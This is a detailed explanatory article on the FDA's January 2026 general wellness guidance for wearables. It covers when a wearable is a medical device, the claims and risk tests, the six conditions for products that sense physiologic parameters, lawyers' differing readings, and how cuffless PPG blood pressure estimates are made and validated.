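# The FDA's January 2026 general wellness guidance for wearables

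## When a wearable counts as a medical device, and what the FDA changed in January 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a legal category that includes both tongue depressors and pacemakers. A simple step counter is a consumer gadget, but many watches, rings and wristbands now estimate the same quantities as a hospital blood pressure monitor, which is a medical device. For about a decade, the FDA has had a policy for such borderline cases. It mostly leaves alone "general wellness" products, which are low-risk products for exercise, sleep, stress and similar purposes. The current version of the policy, *General Wellness* (2026), or "the 2026 guidance", replaced a 2019 text on 6 January 2026. In it, the FDA said for the first time that a wearable may estimate blood pressure, blood glucose and other physiologic parameters (measurements of how the body is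 working) and still be sold without FDA review if it meets a list of conditions.

### What makes a product a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main statute behind the FDA's powers, defines a "device" as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article, including any part or accessory, that has either of two kinds of purpose. The first is medical and covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The second is broader and covers articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Because both depend on what the product is intended for, one product can be a medical device while another with the same optical sensor is not.

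Intended use means the purpose a seller objectively gives a product, which the FDA infers from the seller's claims, the product's design and how the seller distributes it. A disclaimer helps only if the other evidence is consistent with it. A company that prints "not for medical use" on the box but shows the wearer a hypertension warning has still given its product a medical purpose.

Many of the simplest devices need no review before sale. For the rest there are three main routes to market:

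- **510(k).** The company submits evidence that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA's permission is called clearance.
- **De Novo.** This route is for a new type of device of low or moderate risk that has no suitable predecessor. If the FDA grants the request, later companies can use the device as their point of comparison in a 510(k).
- **Premarket approval.** The highest-risk devices, such as many implants, take this route. The company has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, usually with clinical trials.

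"Cleared" and "approved" therefore refer to different amounts of evidence, though advertisements often blur the distinction. Device makers' duties continue after review. They must register with the FDA, list their products, follow labeling and manufacturing rules, and report certain injuries and malfunctions.

### Two ways out of device regulation

A wellness product can escape all this by statute or by the FDA's choice, and the difference matters to anyone relying on it.

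The statutory exclusion applies only to software. In the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on 13 December 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. The wellness exclusion is now section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers software whose purpose is to help people keep up or adopt "a healthy lifestyle", as long as that purpose has nothing to do with diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. The FDA's examples include software that plays music to help a listener relax and software that logs workouts. Neither is a device, so the FDA has no device requirements to enforce or waive.

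The FDA can interpret that exclusion, but only Congress can repeal it, a limit that has come up in the debate over whether the agency should be stricter. *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* (Craven, 2026) describes two papers in the medical journal JAMA. In one, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argued that the agency's hands-off approach may have created a "regulatory gray zone" because consumers mistake health dashboards for medically validated ones. He proposed graduated standards of evidence and noted that policymakers might have to give the FDA more authority to apply them. In the other, Gregory Curfman, the journal's executive editor, pointed out that low-risk wellness software is not a medical device under current law, which the FDA has to follow.

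Everything else depends on enforcement discretion, the FDA's choice not to enforce legal requirements that may still apply to a product. The Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH), the part of the FDA that regulates medical devices, made that choice and wrote the guidance. CDRH "does not intend to examine" a low-risk general wellness product to decide whether it is a device, so the product's legal status stays unresolved. If it is a device, CDRH also does not intend to check whether the maker complies with the rules on registration, premarket notification, labeling, manufacturing and injury reports.

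To qualify as a general wellness product, an article must be intended only for general wellness use and must present a low risk to users and other people. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, sorts such products by purpose and by type:

| Wellness purpose of the low-risk product | Software | Non-software products |
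|---|---|---|
| Maintaining or encouraging general health or a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to disease | Outside the legal definition of a device | Enforcement discretion |
| Relating a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk or impact of certain chronic diseases or conditions | Enforcement discretion | Enforcement discretion |

An app that tracks sleep and exercise to help people get fitter belongs in the top left cell. If its maker adds the claim that these habits "may help living well with anxiety", the app moves down a row and stays unregulated only as long as the FDA chooses not to regulate it.

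A wristband with a sensor is a physical product, so it falls in the right-hand column and its maker relies on enforcement discretion. A feature that takes readings from the body also can't qualify under the bottom row. At an online town hall on the 2026 guidance, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that the wellness products allowed to mention diseases are ones that "do not perform non-invasive sensing of physiologic parameters". A blood pressure or glucose feature therefore fits only in the top-right cell, and its legal position is weaker than a meditation app's.

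### From the 2015 draft to the 2026 guidance

The FDA published the policy as a draft in 2015 and made it final in 2016. It revised the text on 27 September 2019, mainly to reflect the software exclusion Congress had since passed. The next revision came in January 2026.

Much of the policy did not change. A general wellness product still needs a wellness purpose and low risk, and the two kinds of wellness purpose in the table are the same as before. A product still fails the risk test if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone if it isn't subject to specific regulatory controls. Most of the worked examples also date from 2019, according to the law firm Honigman's alert *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026).

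The 2019 guidance did not settle which body measurements could count as wellness. The FDA decided case by case, and not very consistently. Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026), another law firm's alert, reports that the agency had accepted blood oxygen readings as wellness while requiring 510(k) clearance for blood pressure monitors and even for continuous glucose monitors sold for wellness purposes. In a July 2025 warning letter to Whoop, a maker of fitness bands, the FDA treated a blood pressure estimate as inherently medical.

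The FDA made two additions to the policy in 2026. The agency "may consider" a product that uses non-invasive sensing to estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability to be a general wellness product if it meets several conditions on safety, claims and accuracy. The FDA also allows a product to tell its wearer, with limits on the wording, that seeing a health professional may be helpful when a reading falls outside the range suited to wellness use. Three new examples illustrate the additions.

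The example closest to products already on sale is a wrist-worn wearable for assessing activity and recovery. It uses an accelerometer (a motion sensor) to report hours slept and sleep quality. For pulse rate and blood pressure, it uses photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and records how blood volume changes with each heartbeat. Pulse rate comes directly from the time between beats, but software has to infer blood pressure from the signal because the band has no cuff to press on the artery. The FDA accepts this product as general wellness provided that its blood pressure values are validated, meaning the maker has evidence that they reflect the clinical measurement. The product no longer qualifies if the maker's claims for any of its functions imply medical use.

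Another new example is a non-invasive wearable that monitors electrolyte balance, lactate and hemoglobin in elite athletes, which also qualifies if its values are validated.

The remaining example is a wearable that estimates blood glucose through tiny needles so that users can see how foods affect them. Its maker expressly warns people with diabetes or prediabetes not to use it. The FDA accepts that this is a wellness purpose but does not count the product as a general wellness product, because the needles pierce the outer layer of the skin and so it is not low risk. Some early news coverage got this wrong. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported the day after the release that such minimally invasive glucose wearables were general wellness products. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market* likewise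 listed glucose monitors for nutritional choices in the wellness category, without mentioning that the example fails.

### The announcement at CES

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced the change at CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas, along with a companion guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Makary said the new policy created "clear lanes" for "consumer grade" and "medical grade" products and would reduce "subjectivity by regulators and guesswork by developers". In a video posted on X, he presented the two documents as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in artificial intelligence. This was an odd description because, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) remarked in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, neither document specifically mentions artificial intelligence.

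Makary went furthest in a Fox Business interview, which Singh (2026) reported the same day in *US FDA to limit regulation of health and fitness wearables, commissioner says*. If a company's device or software "is simply providing information", Makary said, "they can do that without FDA regulation." "The only stipulation", he said, "is if they make claims of something being medical grade". He added that the agency did not want people changing their medicines because of "just a screening tool" or an estimate.

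A developer who relied on those remarks would misunderstand the policy. The FDA sets six conditions for products that sense physiologic parameters. It also lists five kinds of content that disqualify a product, whether they appear in its advertising or on its screen, and "medical grade" claims are only part of one of the five. The guidance also counts screening for a disease as a medical purpose, so a company that repeated the commissioner's phrase "screening tool" in its marketing could disqualify its product.

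The phrase "without FDA regulation" also overstates how much certainty the agency has given. The guidance says it "does not establish any rights for any person" and does not bind the FDA, and it has not changed the statute or any regulation. A company whose product meets every condition has good reason to expect that the FDA will not intervene, but it has no permit. Buyers get even less assurance, because the agency warns that including a product under the policy "does not establish" that anyone has shown it to be safe or effective for its intended use. A mention of "FDA wellness guidance" on a product page is not evidence that the device's readings are accurate, since the FDA has probably never reviewed them.

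The FDA released the guidance as final without first seeking public comment. Ropes & Gray add that it was not on CDRH's published guidance agenda for the year. People can still send comments, but the FDA says it may not act on them until it next revises the text. Industry did not seem troubled. René Quashie of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group whose members include wearable makers, told Fierce Healthcare that the agency had been talking to companies and associations often, and more than under past administrations. That suggests companies had some chance to raise concerns, but it is little evidence that clinicians or patients did, though they too would normally have been able to object.

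### How large a change it was

Lawyers who read the guidance in its first weeks disagreed about how much it changed. Ropes & Gray wrote that it "significantly expands the scope" of what the FDA will treat as wellness, and the firm considers the agency's reasoning in the Whoop letter incompatible with the new text. Honigman's lawyers thought the talk of deregulation was overdone. They wrote that the two January documents were "not, in fact, wholesale revisions", and they saw the brevity of the FDA's town hall on 11 February 2026, which lasted less than half an hour, as a further sign that little had changed.

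The FDA presents the changes as modest. Its official Henry Roberts opened the town hall by saying that the "basic tenets" of the policy "remain unchanged", and Deoras described the additions as clarifications. The agency has a reason to prefer that word, because under its own regulation on guidance documents it generally seeks public comment before putting a more than minor policy change into effect, though the regulation allows exceptions. Gonzalez and Newberger found the lack of public comment unusual because they considered these changes more than minor. The Congressional Research Service took a position in between, writing that the FDA "clarifies and somewhat expands" the range of products that may qualify.

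The disagreement narrows considerably when each measurement is considered separately. For oxygen saturation, the FDA mostly wrote down what it already tolerated, adding oxygen readings to an older example about monitoring pulse rate during exercise and hiking. For glucose, it opened the policy to non-invasive sensors, but the continuous glucose monitors that people wear today pierce the skin and remain excluded. But for blood pressure, the FDA's position in July 2025 was that an estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, which would make any product that displays one a medical device, however carefully its maker worded the claims. Six months later, the agency published an example of a wristband that displays blood pressure and is a general wellness product. Covington calls this a "course correction", and it is hard to see it as only a "clarification".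 Honigman's own alert gives some support to the view that this was a substantial change, since the firm predicts frustration among companies that had already taken comparable products through full FDA review.

Deoras told the town hall that the FDA does not intend to change the classification of any device it has already authorized, and that it still regulates non-invasive blood pressure devices whose purpose is not solely wellness.

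### The policy since Makary's departure

Makary resigned on 12 May 2026. Perrone and Kim (2026), in *Marty Makary resigns as Trump's FDA chief*, noted that most of the programs he introduced had not gone through federal rulemaking and that successors could easily overturn them. They did not single out the wellness policy, but another commissioner can rewrite it too, because the FDA issued it as guidance without a comment period and can revise it the same way.

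The FDA still listed the January guidance as final in late June 2026 and has announced no amendment as of early December. It has also continued to apply the policy. In June, six weeks after Makary left, the agency dropped its warning letter to Whoop once the company had changed its blood pressure feature (Reuter, 2026, *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*). The agency's guidance plans for the 2027 fiscal year, reported in October, give top priority to documents on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Guidance on pulse oximeters, the medical devices that measure blood oxygen, is in the second tier.

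The FDA's leadership is less settled than the guidance. Kyle Diamantas, previously the agency's top food official, became acting commissioner in May. The Trump administration named Sara Brenner to replace him on 30 November, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) gives 4 December as the date his resignation took effect. Brenner was the FDA's second-ranking official until May, then became a senior counselor to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had praised the guidance in January for freeing wearables from "red tape". A quick reversal under Brenner therefore looks unlikely. But acting heads of agencies can typically serve only about seven months, and the president withdrew his latest nominee for permanent commissioner in November, so a company planning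 a product for 2028 cannot know who will interpret the policy then.

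## Testing a feature's claims and risk

The FDA ends the 2026 guidance with three questions for companies to ask about their products. A product must pass either A1 or A2, which concern its claims, and then A3, which concerns its risk. None of the questions mentions sensors, so a developer who reads only these questions will miss the six conditions earlier in the document for products that estimate physiologic parameters. The FDA does warn that a product that passes A3 is only "likely" to qualify, and that its maker should check the rest of the guidance.

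### A1: claims that mention no disease

Question A1 is whether the product's intended use relates to "maintaining or encouraging a general state of health or a healthy activity". The answer is yes only if all the product's claims are about general health and none refers to a disease or condition. The claims must also fall within seven areas: weight, fitness, stress and relaxation, mental sharpness, sleep, self-esteem, and sexual function.

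Those areas are broad enough that the FDA accepts claims to track sleep trends, improve concentration and even increase the flow of qi "energy". Qi is a concept from traditional Chinese medicine with no scientific basis, so A1 does not test whether a claim is true.

A claim fails A1 when it moves from improving ordinary function to treating, diagnosing or restoring something. Many of the FDA's examples pair up by subject:

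| Subject | Passes A1 | Fails A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Assists with weight loss goals | Treats or diagnoses obesity |
| Stress | Helps the user manage stress | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
| Muscle | Increases muscle size | Treats muscle atrophy |
| Sexual function | Enhances sexual performance | Treats erectile dysfunction |
| Mobility | Helps people with impaired mobility take part in recreation, such as with a sport wheelchair | Enables amputees to walk, such as with a prosthetic leg |

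A claim can name an organ without naming a disease. In the FDA's Example 2, software that records workouts so that people can "improve or maintain good cardiovascular health" passes. The same sensor data can support both a passing claim and a failing one. *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* (2026), an alert from the law firm Blank Rome, contrasts a feature that advises on sleep quality with one that uses the same data to look for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The FDA regulates only the apnea feature.

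The intended users matter too. At the FDA's February town hall, Deoras said that wellness products can be for children as well as adults, but that measuring blood oxygen in infants may not relate to general health or a healthy activity. He did not explain why, but infants don't train or hike, and a parent who monitors a baby's oxygen is probably worried about illness. Deoras also said that urine test strips could qualify in principle, but that the design and labeling of today's strips suggest medical uses, such as finding urinary tract infections.

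### A2: claims that name a disease

A product whose claims name a disease goes to A2, which has two questions. The first is whether experts generally accept that healthy lifestyle choices play an important role in outcomes for that disease. The second is whether the maker links lifestyle to a chronic disease in one of two set phrases, "may help to reduce the risk of" or, for people who already have the disease, "may help living well with". If either answer is no, the product is outside the policy.

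In the claims that pass, the product encourages a habit that may help with the disease. In one of the FDA's examples, the product promotes physical activity, which may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. In another, it teaches breathing and relaxation techniques that may help people live well with migraines. In Example 4, software reminds people to keep their skin out of strong sunlight, which may help reduce the risk of skin cancer. The claim "this app prevents migraines" would fail because it credits the app itself with a medical effect.

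A company needs evidence that the habit affects the disease, but the FDA does not ask it to show that its own app changes anyone's habits. The FDA looks for this evidence in peer-reviewed publications or official statements from professional bodies such as the American Heart Association, and it names heart disease, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes as suitable subjects for claims. The claim "may help to reduce the risk of type 1 diabetes" would fail despite its acceptable wording, because type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune disease that a healthy lifestyle is not known to prevent.

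The FDA varies its own formula slightly. Its examples include "may help reduce the risk of", without the "to", and "may help reduce the risk for developing", so small changes in grammar are probably harmless. Dropping "may help" is riskier, because "reduces the risk of type 2 diabetes" is a claim of prevention.

### A3: whether the product is low risk

A product that passes A1 or A2 still has to be low risk. It fails if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

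1. Is it invasive? The FDA defines this as penetrating or piercing the skin or mucous membranes, so even a needle too short to hurt counts.
2. Is it implanted?
3. Does it involve an intervention or technology that may endanger users or other people unless specific regulatory controls apply? The FDA's examples of such risks are lasers and radiation.

A product with acceptable claims must still be low risk to qualify. The FDA excludes a laser for rejuvenating facial skin because it can burn skin and eyes, an electrical stimulator for improving memory because of the risks from the current, and tanning lamps because they increase the risk of skin cancer.

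A product's purpose can affect its risk as well as its claims. Example 6, a tool that exfoliates the skin without piercing it, passes. If the maker intends the same exfoliation to help a drug get through the skin's outer layer, the FDA treats the tool as invasive.

The FDA also recommends asking whether CDRH actively regulates products of the same type. Its example is external penile rigidity devices, which help maintain an erection. Makers can sell these without a 510(k), but the FDA imposes special controls on them because they can injure tissue, so it does not consider them low risk. A device that is exempt from review before sale or in class I, the lowest of the FDA's three regulatory classes, is not necessarily low risk.

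The FDA is mostly concerned here with physical risks. In Example 2, which covers workout software, it acknowledges that recording exercise has risks "such as inaccuracy" but finds no safety problem as long as the maker makes no disease claims. That is reasonable for calories burned but less convincing for blood pressure, because someone with undiagnosed hypertension might see a reassuring figure and skip a checkup even if the maker never mentioned disease. *General Wellness or Medical Device?* (Sullivan, Shlesinger and colleagues, 2026) lists "informational and behavioral safety risks" among four gaps in the guidance. The FDA addresses part of the problem elsewhere by requiring validation of numbers that look clinical.

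### The six conditions for sensors

Wearables that estimate physiologic parameters have to meet six conditions, and the outputs must be "intended solely for wellness uses". The parameters that the FDA names, such as blood pressure, are only examples, so the list is open. The conditions are:

1. The product is non-invasive and not implanted. This repeats the first two risk questions.
2. It involves no intervention or technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. This repeats the third risk question. The sensor does not have to be optical. Deoras said that products with an inflatable cuff may qualify, depending on the context of use.
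3. It is not intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, prevent or treat a disease or condition. "Prevent" is the easiest of these words to overlook. A maker who advertises a band that "helps prevent hypertension" may think of that as wellness, but it is a medical purpose.
4. It is not intended to substitute for a device that the FDA has authorized, cleared or approved. A company cannot tell customers that its band replaces their home blood pressure cuff. Blank Rome points out that the previous guidance had similar language, but only as part of judging risk.
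5. It has no claims, functions or outputs that prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management. This covers what the software does as well as what the company advertises. An app that told a user to take another tablet would fail even if no advertisement mentioned it.
6. It shows no values that mimic those used clinically unless the maker has validated them. A display of "128/82" looks just like a reading from a cuff, so the maker needs evidence that it reflects one.

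King & Spalding's summary of the guidance, *FDA Updates General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Guidance Documents* (2026), lists five criteria for sensors but omits the condition on risky technology.

After the conditions, the FDA names some products it still considers medical: blood pressure monitors, fingerstick glucose meters, continuous glucose monitors, devices that record and analyze electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and any product whose outputs people use to make treatment decisions, such as how much medicine to take.

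The FDA presents these as examples of products intended to measure the body "for medical or clinical purposes". It doesn't say whether a product that measures the same thing for another purpose could fall outside the list. In January, Covington asked whether any measurement was so closely tied to disease that it could never count as wellness. A month later, two of the firm's lawyers answered in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) that no parameter is now "automatically disqualifying". That is well supported for blood pressure, because the FDA gives an example of a wellness use, but it is only an inference for electrocardiograms, which have no such example.

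### How the test applies to the FDA's own examples

Example 5 is a portable product that monitors pulse rate, oxygen saturation or both during exercise and hiking. It passes A1 because exercise and hiking are healthy activities and the claim names no disease, and it passes A3 because the technology is safe. The FDA requires validated values in Examples 7 and 9 but not in this one, probably because most of this example is older than the validation condition. The six conditions cover oxygen saturation, so a maker should still assume that validation applies.

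Example 7, the wristband that shows blood pressure, passes A1 because its purpose is to assess activity and recovery. It passes A3 because an accelerometer and a PPG sensor are harmless. It meets the sixth sensor condition if the blood pressure values are validated. An implied medical use for any one function rules out the whole product, so the band could be disqualified by a single claim that implies a medical use for its pulse feature.

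Implied medical claims can also bring a product under FDA review. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) is therefore too generous in describing many products as falling outside review "as long as they avoid explicit medical claims". Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its "General Wellness" Device Framework* (2026) asks how a blood pressure sensor can avoid implying a medical use at all, and suggests that contraindications (warnings about who should not use a product) or disclaimers might help.

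Example 8 partly supports that suggestion. The FDA cites the glucose wearable's warning to people with diabetes or prediabetes as a reason to accept its claim as a wellness claim, and the product fails only at A3, because of its microneedles. According to King & Spalding, the example settled whether a continuous glucose monitor could count as low risk, which had been unclear under the earlier guidance.

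The law firm McGuireWoods misreads the guidance in *Signaling More Flexibility, FDA Says More Wearable Devices Qualify for General Wellness* (2026), which tells clients that glucose wearables "using minimally or non-invasive technology" can qualify, when only the non-invasive ones can. Deoras offered developers another option at the town hall, saying that software that gives wellness advice based on readings from a separate glucose monitor may qualify, even though the monitor remains a regulated device.

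Example 9, the athletes' wearable, monitors lactate and hemoglobin without a needle. One of the FDA's examples of a product that is not low risk is similar in that it suggests ways to improve athletic performance based on lactic acid, but it requires blood drawn from a vein.

The FDA's Example 9 includes other details that suggest a wellness purpose. The maker advertises the product to elite athletes, the label limits it to exercise and fitness, and the product carries a disclaimer about diagnosis. The FDA does not say which of these a maker could leave out. A company selling a hemoglobin tracker to the general public would have a weaker case for a wellness purpose, because doctors use low hemoglobin to diagnose anemia and many buyers would want the tracker for that.

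### One wristband, two claims

Suppose a company makes a wristband that uses a PPG sensor to estimate blood pressure overnight. Each morning the app shows the estimate next to the number of hours slept. The company has test results showing that the estimate reflects cuff readings, and the app sends no alerts. The table shows how the test applies to the band with two different advertising lines and everything else unchanged.

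| Step | "See how your sleep and training relate to your blood pressure" | "Spot the early signs of high blood pressure while you sleep" |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes. The claim is about sleep and fitness and names no disease. Go to A3. | No. The claim names a condition. Go to A2. |
| A2 | Not needed. | No. Lifestyle does affect high blood pressure, but the claim is about detecting it and uses neither required phrase. The test ends here. |
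| A3 | Yes. The band is not invasive or implanted, and the FDA accepts this kind of sensor in Example 7. | Not reached, although the hardware is just as safe. |
| Six sensor conditions | Met. | Not reached, but the band would fail the third, because looking for signs of a condition is a diagnostic purpose. |
| Result | General wellness product | Outside the policy |

The second line would still be a problem without the words "high blood pressure". "Hospital-quality blood pressure checks while you sleep" names no disease, but it implies clinical use and claims equivalence with medical equipment. The company also has to keep all its materials consistent with the first line, because the FDA expects instructions, promotional materials and other marketing to match the stated wellness use. A single advertisement with the second line could undermine the wellness claim, even if the product page is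 careful.

### Whether a product with a sensor can name a disease

The company might instead prefer a third line: "Good sleep and regular exercise may help to reduce the risk of high blood pressure. Track both with your band." This seems to pass A2 because it attributes the lower risk to the habits, uses the required phrase and names a disease that the FDA lists as suitable.

But the FDA also writes, just after the sensor conditions, that products do not qualify if their labeling, advertising, user interface or functionality includes "references to specific diseases, clinical conditions, or diagnostic thresholds". This sentence makes no exception for claims that pass A2. Its subject is just "Products", so read literally it would cover every wellness product, and A2 would have no purpose.

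Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) pointed out this conflict two weeks after the release. The firm found it unclear how a product meant to help people live well with a disease could avoid mentioning the disease, and hoped the FDA would correct the text. Sullivan and colleagues also list inconsistent boundaries between wellness and medical use as one of the four gaps they identify.

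Other lawyers read the passage in ways that reduce the conflict. Covington and King & Spalding describe the ban as applying to products with physiologic sensors. That reading fits the ban's position in the document and leaves A2 in force for other products, such as a diet app. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026) describes the ban less strictly, saying that products with disease references "may fall outside" the policy. The FDA's sentence contains no "may", so Covington's reading is better.

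At the town hall, the FDA gave two different answers on whether wellness products that sense physiologic parameters can refer to diseases. Deoras said that wellness products that name diseases do not sense physiologic parameters. He said this was "discussed in the guidance", but the guidance contains no such statement. The slides for the event, *Refresh on General Wellness* (Roberts and Deoras, 2026), list disease references among the things that disqualify non-invasive sensing products, but with an exception in parentheses for references that fit the A2 category. According to the FDA's transcript, Deoras left out the exception when he presented that slide.

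The rule that a sensing product cannot use A2 therefore rests on the guidance's flat prohibition and one spoken answer, and one slide conflicts with it. The company should drop its third line because the slide is a poor basis for a launch, though it would be a useful defense if the FDA ever objected to such a claim.

The company should also check the rest of its app, because the prohibition covers a product's whole user interface. A lesson on living well with type 2 diabetes might violate it if it appears a few screens away from a blood pressure feature. The FDA has not addressed this situation, but a company that needs an answer can ask for written feedback before launch. Hogan Lovells' *FDA Town Hall Sheds New Light on Updated General Wellness Policy* (2026) gives the review time as 75 days.

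Warnings that name a disease to discourage patients who have it from using the product seem safer. In Example 8, the FDA counts such a warning in the product's favor, although a strict reading of the prohibition would rule it out too.

### Why blood pressure passes when the FDA regulates blood pressure monitors

The FDA's acceptance of the band in Example 7 as low risk also seems inconsistent with its advice under A3 to consider whether CDRH regulates products of the same type. The FDA uses that reasoning to exclude penile rigidity devices, but CDRH actively regulates blood pressure monitors too, and the band looks like the same type of product. Honigman quotes the regulation, which covers devices that provide a signal for deriving blood pressure "through the use of transducers placed on the surface of the body". A transducer turns a physical quantity into a signal, so an optical sensor on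 the wrist seems to fit. The definition doesn't mention diagnosis, and the FDA has authorized products under it whose makers never explicitly referred to high or low blood pressure.

Danzis and Dworkin explain this by the product's purpose. In their view, the FDA used to draw the line based only on what a product measures, and now also considers "how and why". Deoras says the FDA still regulates non-invasive blood pressure devices "when they are not intended solely for a general wellness intended use", which supports their view. On this reading, a fitness band and a blood pressure monitor are different types because people use them for different things. But A1 and A2 already test a product's purpose, so if this explanation were right, the advice under A3 would add very little.

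The FDA only "recommends" that companies consider existing regulation, so existing regulation may be one factor among several, and other facts can outweigh it. Alternatively, Example 7 may be an exception for blood pressure, made because the agency had changed its mind about that measurement.

The choice between these explanations hardly matters to a maker of a blood pressure band, because Example 7 covers the product. It matters to anyone measuring something that the FDA regulates and has not mentioned favorably. For instance, a band that records electrocardiograms purely for training might qualify if purpose is the deciding factor, but it would not if Example 7 is an exception.

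Lawyers also disagree about the legal basis for leaving the band in Example 7 unregulated. Blank Rome asks whether the FDA considers the band exempt by statute or is only exercising enforcement discretion, and notes that under a statutory exemption the agency could not investigate whether the band's values are validated. Hogan Lovells describes wellness products as outside the FDA's authority, so it is unsure how the agency could demand validation data. King & Spalding reads the example as enforcement discretion.

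The guidance's wording supports King & Spalding's reading. For Examples 1 to 3, all software with no disease claims, the FDA states that the function "is not a device function". It does not say this about the wristband, and in the heading above the examples it describes some wellness products as medical devices for which it does not intend to enforce requirements. If the band is a device, the FDA keeps its legal powers over it and can use them if the blood pressure figures prove unfounded.

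The FDA's treatment of accuracy is also awkward, because a company must validate any clinical-looking values it shows but may not claim "clinical accuracy". In principle, it can comply with both rules by holding the evidence without advertising it. But Deoras said at the town hall that the FDA encourages companies to make their validation results public. Danzis and Dworkin ask how a company can tell customers its figures are reliable without making a prohibited claim. The FDA has not said, for example, whether a product page may link to a published study comparing the band with a cuff.

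## Validating a number that looks like a clinical reading

The last of the six sensor conditions is that a product's values must not "mimic those used clinically unless validated". The FDA gives manufacturer testing and peer-reviewed clinical literature as examples of validating evidence, but does not explain what either has to show.

### What the FDA left open

The FDA sets no limit on how far a value may be from the truth. It doesn't say how many people a company should test, what ages or skin tones to include, or what to compare the product with. A company could test 20 of its own employees, all seated and within an hour of setting up the band, and describe that as manufacturer testing. The company does not have to submit the results to the FDA or publish them, although at the town hall Deoras encouraged publication.

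The FDA also doesn't say whether the published literature has to be about the company's own product, and findings about one cuffless device may not apply to another. According to the scoping review *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)*, researchers have calibrated these devices in different ways, compared them with different references and applied different standards.

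The word "mimic" is also open to interpretation. "128/82" clearly mimics a cuff reading and a score of 7 out of 10 doesn't, but it's unclear whether a range such as "120 to 130" does. The athletes' wearable in Example 9 shows ranges instead of single values from its own optical sensor, and the FDA still asks for validated values. A company that replaces a number with a range should assume that it still needs evidence.

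The same gaps affect glucose, lactate and hemoglobin readings. For blood pressure, a company can at least use the tests that regulators use for medical devices. But the best-known test is a poor check on cuffless bands because of how they produce a reading.

### From a light signal to a blood pressure figure

The survey *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2026) describes the PPG signal as the sum of two parts. Skin, bone, muscle and venous blood produce a large steady part, and arterial blood adds a small part that rises and falls with each heartbeat. Software filters the signal, cuts it into single beats and discards the poor ones. It then uses the shape of each pulse, its timing, or both to estimate blood pressure.

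A pulse has a steep upstroke, a peak, often a small notch when the aortic valve closes, and a second, lower peak from waves reflected from the far end of the circulation. The slope, width and second peak vary with arterial stiffness, so they carry some information about blood pressure. But cold skin or a tight strap can change them too, and at the wrist the notch is often missing.

Timing has a firmer basis in physics. Arteries stiffen as the pressure inside them rises, and a pulse travels faster along a stiffer tube. The Moens–Korteweg equation gives the speed *v* as

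v = √(Eh / 2rρ)

where *E* is the stiffness of the artery wall, *h* its thickness, *r* the artery's radius and *ρ* the density of blood. Hongyo, Hirayama and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm*, describe a commercial algorithm that combines this with a second equation, E = E₀e^(αP), in which stiffness grows exponentially with the pressure *P*. Suppose that a cuff reading gives the pressure P₀ at a moment when the pulse takes time T₀ to travel between two points. If it later takes time *T*, the two equations give

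P = P₀ − (2/α) ln(T / T₀)

The artery's thickness, radius and baseline stiffness cancel out, so the band doesn't need their values and a single cuff reading can be enough to calibrate a device. But they cancel out only if they have stayed the same since that reading. If α is 0.017 per mmHg (millimeters of mercury, the unit of blood pressure) and the artery becomes 10% stiffer for a reason other than blood pressure, the formula gives a false rise of 5.6 mmHg.

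A device needs sensors at two places along the arteries to time a pulse directly. Some devices instead start timing from the heart's electrical signal, but the result then includes the delay before the aortic valve opens, which varies with stress and medication. A wristband with one PPG sensor must rely mostly on pulse shape.

No simple formula connects pulse shape to pressure, so developers fit a statistical model, often a neural network, to recordings from people whose blood pressure they know. Many of those recordings come from intensive care units and operating rooms, where patients are often sedated and have a pressure sensor inside an artery. Such a model may transfer badly to healthy people who are walking around. Potail and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the best model's average systolic error was 13.9 mmHg without personal calibration and 9.0 mmHg with it. (Systolic pressure,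 the first number in a reading, is the peak as the heart beats. Diastolic pressure is the low point between beats.)

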